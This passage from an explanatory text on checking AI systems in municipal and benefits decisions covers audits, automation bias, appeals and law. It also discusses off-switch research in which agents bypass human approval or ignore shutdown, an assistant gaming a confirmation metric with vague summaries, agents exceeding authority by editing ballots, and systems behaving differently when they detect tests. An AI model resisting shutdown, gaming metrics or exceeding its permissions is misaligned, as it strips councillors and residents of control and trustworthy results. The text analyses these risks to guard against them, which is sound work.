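A random audit is good at detecting common errors, including those that nobody complains about, such as payments to people who weren't entitled to them. But it is likely to miss rare errors, however serious. Suppose that four of the 40,000 decisions wrongly end the home care of someone who can't feed himself. A sample of 200 has about a 2 per cent chance of including any of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to read about 21,000 files.

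The agency needs to look for such errors where they would do the most damage. If 500 of the year's decisions end somebody's care, staff can check each one before it takes effect. The agency can also write test cases with known answers, such as a man with no relatives whose two medical reports contradict each other, and run them through the system after every update. These tests cover only dangers somebody has thought of. Checking the 500 decisions would miss a man whose needs doubled while his hours of care stayed the same, because the system would have filed his case under "no change".

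An audit's findings also depend on the standard of correctness it uses. An auditor who checked Robodebt files against the agency's own averaging rule would have found very few errors, because the software applied that rule accurately.

### Reviewers who defer

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong decision she sees, but she may miss some if she sees the system's answer first. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias persists with AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

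*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score didn't make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in those decisions because participants stayed close to it.

Other studies are less discouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who judged questions in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. The child-protection staff in Allegheny County, who followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, fit this pattern.

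Working conditions may discourage even an expert caseworker from disagreeing with a tool's recommendation. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. According to the public register of algorithms, the caseworker has the final say. A civil society participant in the study noted that the register can't show whether she is short of time. If she departs from Avola's recommendation, she may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check. She may also trust the tool more because it seems only to apply the law. The study identified these pressures as a way the safeguard could fail, but didn't measure how often it does.

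The research doesn't support assuming either that reviewers will catch the system's errors or that they will approve everything, so a town would do better to test its own reviewers. Agreement rates won't help, because a careless reviewer with a poor system could agree with it 98 per cent of the time, just as a careful reviewer with a good system could. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists, describes a more informative measure from earlier medical research, which counts how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong answer from the system.

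For example, a reviewer decides 100 files by herself and then sees the system's answers, including 20 that the town has deliberately made wrong. If she decided those 20 files correctly but changes eight of her decisions to match the system, she accepts its wrong answers 40 per cent of the time. If an auditor missed errors at that rate and found none in a sample of 200, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, which would mean up to 1,000 wrong decisions instead of 600. The simplest remedy is to have auditors record their own decisions before they see the system's. This takes longer, but an audit involves only a few hundred files.

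### Appeals and an expiry date

Appeals involve the applicant, who knows the case best and has the strongest reason to find a mistake. They can catch an isolated error that no sample would include, such as a file that records a woman's dead husband as her carer. They miss errors that benefit the applicant, since she won't complain, and errors that she can't recognise. If 600 people are wrongly refused help and one in ten appeals, the agency receives only 60 valid appeals, so the number of appeals understates the number of mistakes.

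*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on the official's judgement and should also examine whether the person affected can "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. By this standard, a form that only lets an applicant tick "I disagree" is barely an appeal. The applicant needs to see the facts the system used and the reason for the result, and to be able to add missing information. If people live on the benefit, payments should continue until someone decides the appeal.

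A successful appeal should also help people who didn't appeal. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, whose written reasons guide later decisions in similar cases. An agency could do something similar by recording why each appeal succeeded, searching its files for the same fault and reopening the affected cases, which the agency behind Robodebt did not do.

The last check is an expiry date. The system's authority ends on, say, 31 December 2028 unless the council votes to renew it, so the power returns to the councillors if they do nothing. This lets the council catch gradual changes that no single complaint reveals, such as a new housing estate that makes old data misleading or a growing habit of approving whatever the system proposes. It also means somebody has to assemble the results of the other checks. But an expiry date doesn't prevent harm before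 it arrives, and it can't undo irreversible decisions such as demolishing a pool.

Renewal can easily become a formality if the council can no longer do the work itself. After five years, the officer who used to draft the budget may have retired, and the supplier may hold the only usable copy of the records. The town can guard against this by having staff prepare one budget by hand each year, by owning its data and keeping it in a format that other software can read, and by switching the system off for a week to find out what breaks.

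### What the law requires

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions authorised by national laws that contain suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others draw strongly on it. A benefits office therefore can't be sure of avoiding the rule by having an official sign whatever the software recommends.

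The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Public bodies must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them for such systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force. A benefits office in the EU must already follow the data protection rules but has no duty yet under Article 14.

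An older protection in American law, which doesn't mention computers, comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends someone's welfare payments, so people can object before they lose the money. Such a rule would have helped the families whose benefits the Dutch authorities stopped first and investigated later.

None of these rules clearly covers the choice among the town's five projects. Choosing the pool over the roads doesn't decide any individual's eligibility for a benefit, so it probably wouldn't fall under the AI Act's category for public benefits. The town would have to impose most of these checks on itself.

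### The off-switch game

A council can switch off a program that only recommends budgets. It may have more trouble stopping an agent that signs contracts, moves money and uses the town's computers, if being stopped would keep the agent from reaching its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a machine would have a reason to let people stop it.

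The machine in their model considers one action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human control; propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the machine off; or switch itself off. The machine is designed to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain whether the action is good. If the human stops only bad actions, waiting is never worse on average than acting at once, because the good actions still go ahead and the bad ones are stopped. This is the value-of-information argument again, with the human's decision providing the information that the answer to a question would.

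Suppose the town's agent is about to sign the contract for the pool repair. It estimates that the net benefit to the town is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so signing now is worth 10 on average. If it waits for the council's decision, there is a 60 per cent chance that the benefit is positive and the council approves. The average benefit in that case is 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

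| Range of benefits the agent thinks possible | Value of signing now | Value of waiting for a council that never errs | Council error rate above which signing now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

The agent gains less by waiting as it becomes more confident that the repair is good, and it gains nothing if it is certain. The last column allows for a council that sometimes rejects a good contract or approves a bad one.

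The table contains only the agent's beliefs, which may be false. Suppose the repair would do harm, and both the agent and the council know that the council errs 1 per cent of the time. An agent with the beliefs in the top row waits, and the council almost certainly stops it. An agent with the beliefs in the bottom row signs without giving the council the chance to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use. They also found that keeping a machine willing to wait has a greater downside when it has more options, which is a problem for anyone with a long list of projects.

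Sometimes a machine is right not to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that rated the council's judgment as poor would also deny the councillors an off switch.

### Why the incentive may fail

The figure of 1.2 per cent comes from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), which uses the example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for its owner. Neth argues that a machine with an accurate picture of human beings will expect some misleading answers, because people lie, sometimes for strategic reasons, and deceive themselves. The machine may also mishear an honest answer and take a yes for a no. It may still listen to the owner without deferring, and if it is confident enough, it will book the hotel whatever the owner replies. Neth points out that designers who rely on the machine's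 uncertainty to avoid having to specify a person's goals correctly must instead get its initial beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. He adds that a machine built to give special weight to the worst case may avoid information altogether, because information can mislead.

A different problem arises even if nobody makes mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a machine and a human who each know something the other doesn't. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one the code works on.

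| Gain from running the code | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system, where running the code averages −1, and agree on the new one, where it averages +2. This yields an average gain of 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average gain rises to 1.75. So a well-meaning assistant with a perfectly rational user would still sometimes bypass her. The same could happen with an agent that had read 1,000 letters from residents, because it would know a great deal that the council didn't. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the machine defer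 less, so briefing the councillors more fully won't necessarily solve the problem.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example with a 10 per cent chance of a programming error that puts a plus sign where a minus should be in the machine's description of human goals. In half of the cases with this error, the machine does something that leaves the human 50 worse off, and it ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that continuing is better. These cases reduce the expected result by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain even when everything works. If the machine is instead built to always obey a shutdown order, the human can expect to gain 0.9. But the losses return if the machine can avoid reaching the point where the order applies.

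Another objection is that the machine's uncertainty may not last. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and describes it as a response to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. A machine that wants to learn people's goals could keep running, study them until there was nothing more to learn, and then act on its conclusions, with no further reason to defer. Defenders of the approach can reply that a machine that had learned the right goals wouldn't need correcting, which is true if its starting assumptions were sound. But if it had wrongly assumed that people who never visit a library don't want one, as in Pavel's case, more observation would only make it more certain of its mistake.

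Uncertainty is still useful despite these criticisms. A system that represents its own uncertainty honestly is easier to correct than one that doesn't, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the machine must have some uncertainty if it is to leave its off switch alone. But the incentive to leave the switch alone is least reliable when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, which is also when an off switch is most valuable.

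*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes ranking goals instead, so that the machine considers its task only after satisfying separate safety goals, such as leaving the off switch alone. Carey wants machines that obey a shutdown order as long as one small, verified part works. A town can apply his idea without new theory by keeping final control outside the AI system. If the bank pays contractors only on the treasurer's signature, the council's power to stop a payment doesn't depend on the agent's conclusions about the pool.

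### Stand-ins and exceeded authority

More capable systems could also defeat the ordinary checks, for example by pursuing a measurable stand-in for the goal. Suppose the town rewards its assistant when residents confirm the wishes it has inferred. The assistant could raise its score by understanding people better, or by writing summaries too vague to reject, such as "You want good local services." With vague summaries, confirmations would rise to 99 per cent, but the council would learn nothing about what residents want. A stronger system is better at finding such shortcuts, so a measure that worked for one version may fail for the next. The town can make this harder by keeping some tests secret and by checking the assistant's inferences against choices that residents later make themselves.

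A system can also go beyond the authority it was given. An agent asked to draft a budget might email contractors for lower quotes, or correct what it takes to be mistakes in the ballot file. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The checks described so far mostly examine decisions, so they could miss this. The budget might be excellent even if the agent changed 12 ballots to produce it. To catch such behaviour, the town needs a log of everything the agent does, stored on a computer the agent can't alter, and someone to read that log. Better still, the agent should have no permission to edit ballots or send email. A trial run is also less reassuring for a very capable system, which might be able to tell that its decisions have no effect yet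 and behave differently once they do.

### Who sets the tests

Every check needs a standard, such as a limit on wrongful refusals, and a supplier or treasurer who sets it alone has considerable power over the result. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose giving this power to the people affected. They call their approach collective control and base it on social choice theory, the study of rules for combining preferences.

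They identify points in the making of an AI system where people could make decisions together. The first decision is whether to build a system for a given purpose at all. Later ones include what data it learns from, what objective it is given, which principles it follows and whether it has passed its tests. Each use needs separate approval, so a town that authorised a system to rank road repairs would need to decide again before using it to rank housing applicants.

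For numerical limits, they suggest procedures based on the median. Suppose five members of a residents' panel would accept wrongful refusal rates of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 10 per cent. The median is 1 per cent, and the member who answered 10 couldn't raise it by answering 50 instead. The panel's limit then determines the size of the audit. To establish that the error rate is below 1 per cent, auditors would need to check about 300 files and find no errors; 200 would be too few.

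Bachmann and colleagues also treat the finished system as a voting rule, since it turns a case and everyone's stated wishes into an outcome. Researchers can therefore test it for the properties they would want in an election, such as that nobody should do worse by taking part. The town could run the system on many past cases, with and without one resident's wishes, and count how often including them led to a result she liked less. The town could also compare the budget the system produces using everyone's wishes with the one it produces using none. If all the residents prefer the budget produced without their wishes, consulting them has made things worse.

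Equal treatment is a less useful test than it sounds. As Bachmann and colleagues note, a system that ignores everybody treats everybody equally.

The proposal is a framework, and nobody has yet shown that a public body could run it. Bachmann and colleagues don't settle who counts as affected, and they acknowledge that people without technical training find it hard to form views on technical choices. They leave monitoring and audits after deployment out of scope, though they hope auditors will adopt some of their measures.

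One of those measures would suit the review before an expiry date. It tracks whether a system repeatedly disregards the same people, even though each decision may be defensible. The 150 residents who approved the ramps are 15 per cent of the town. Over ten annual budgets of €500,000, their proportional share would be €750,000. If the town had spent only €60,000 on projects they approved in that time, the council would have a reason to change the system, even if auditors had found no error in any of the budgets.
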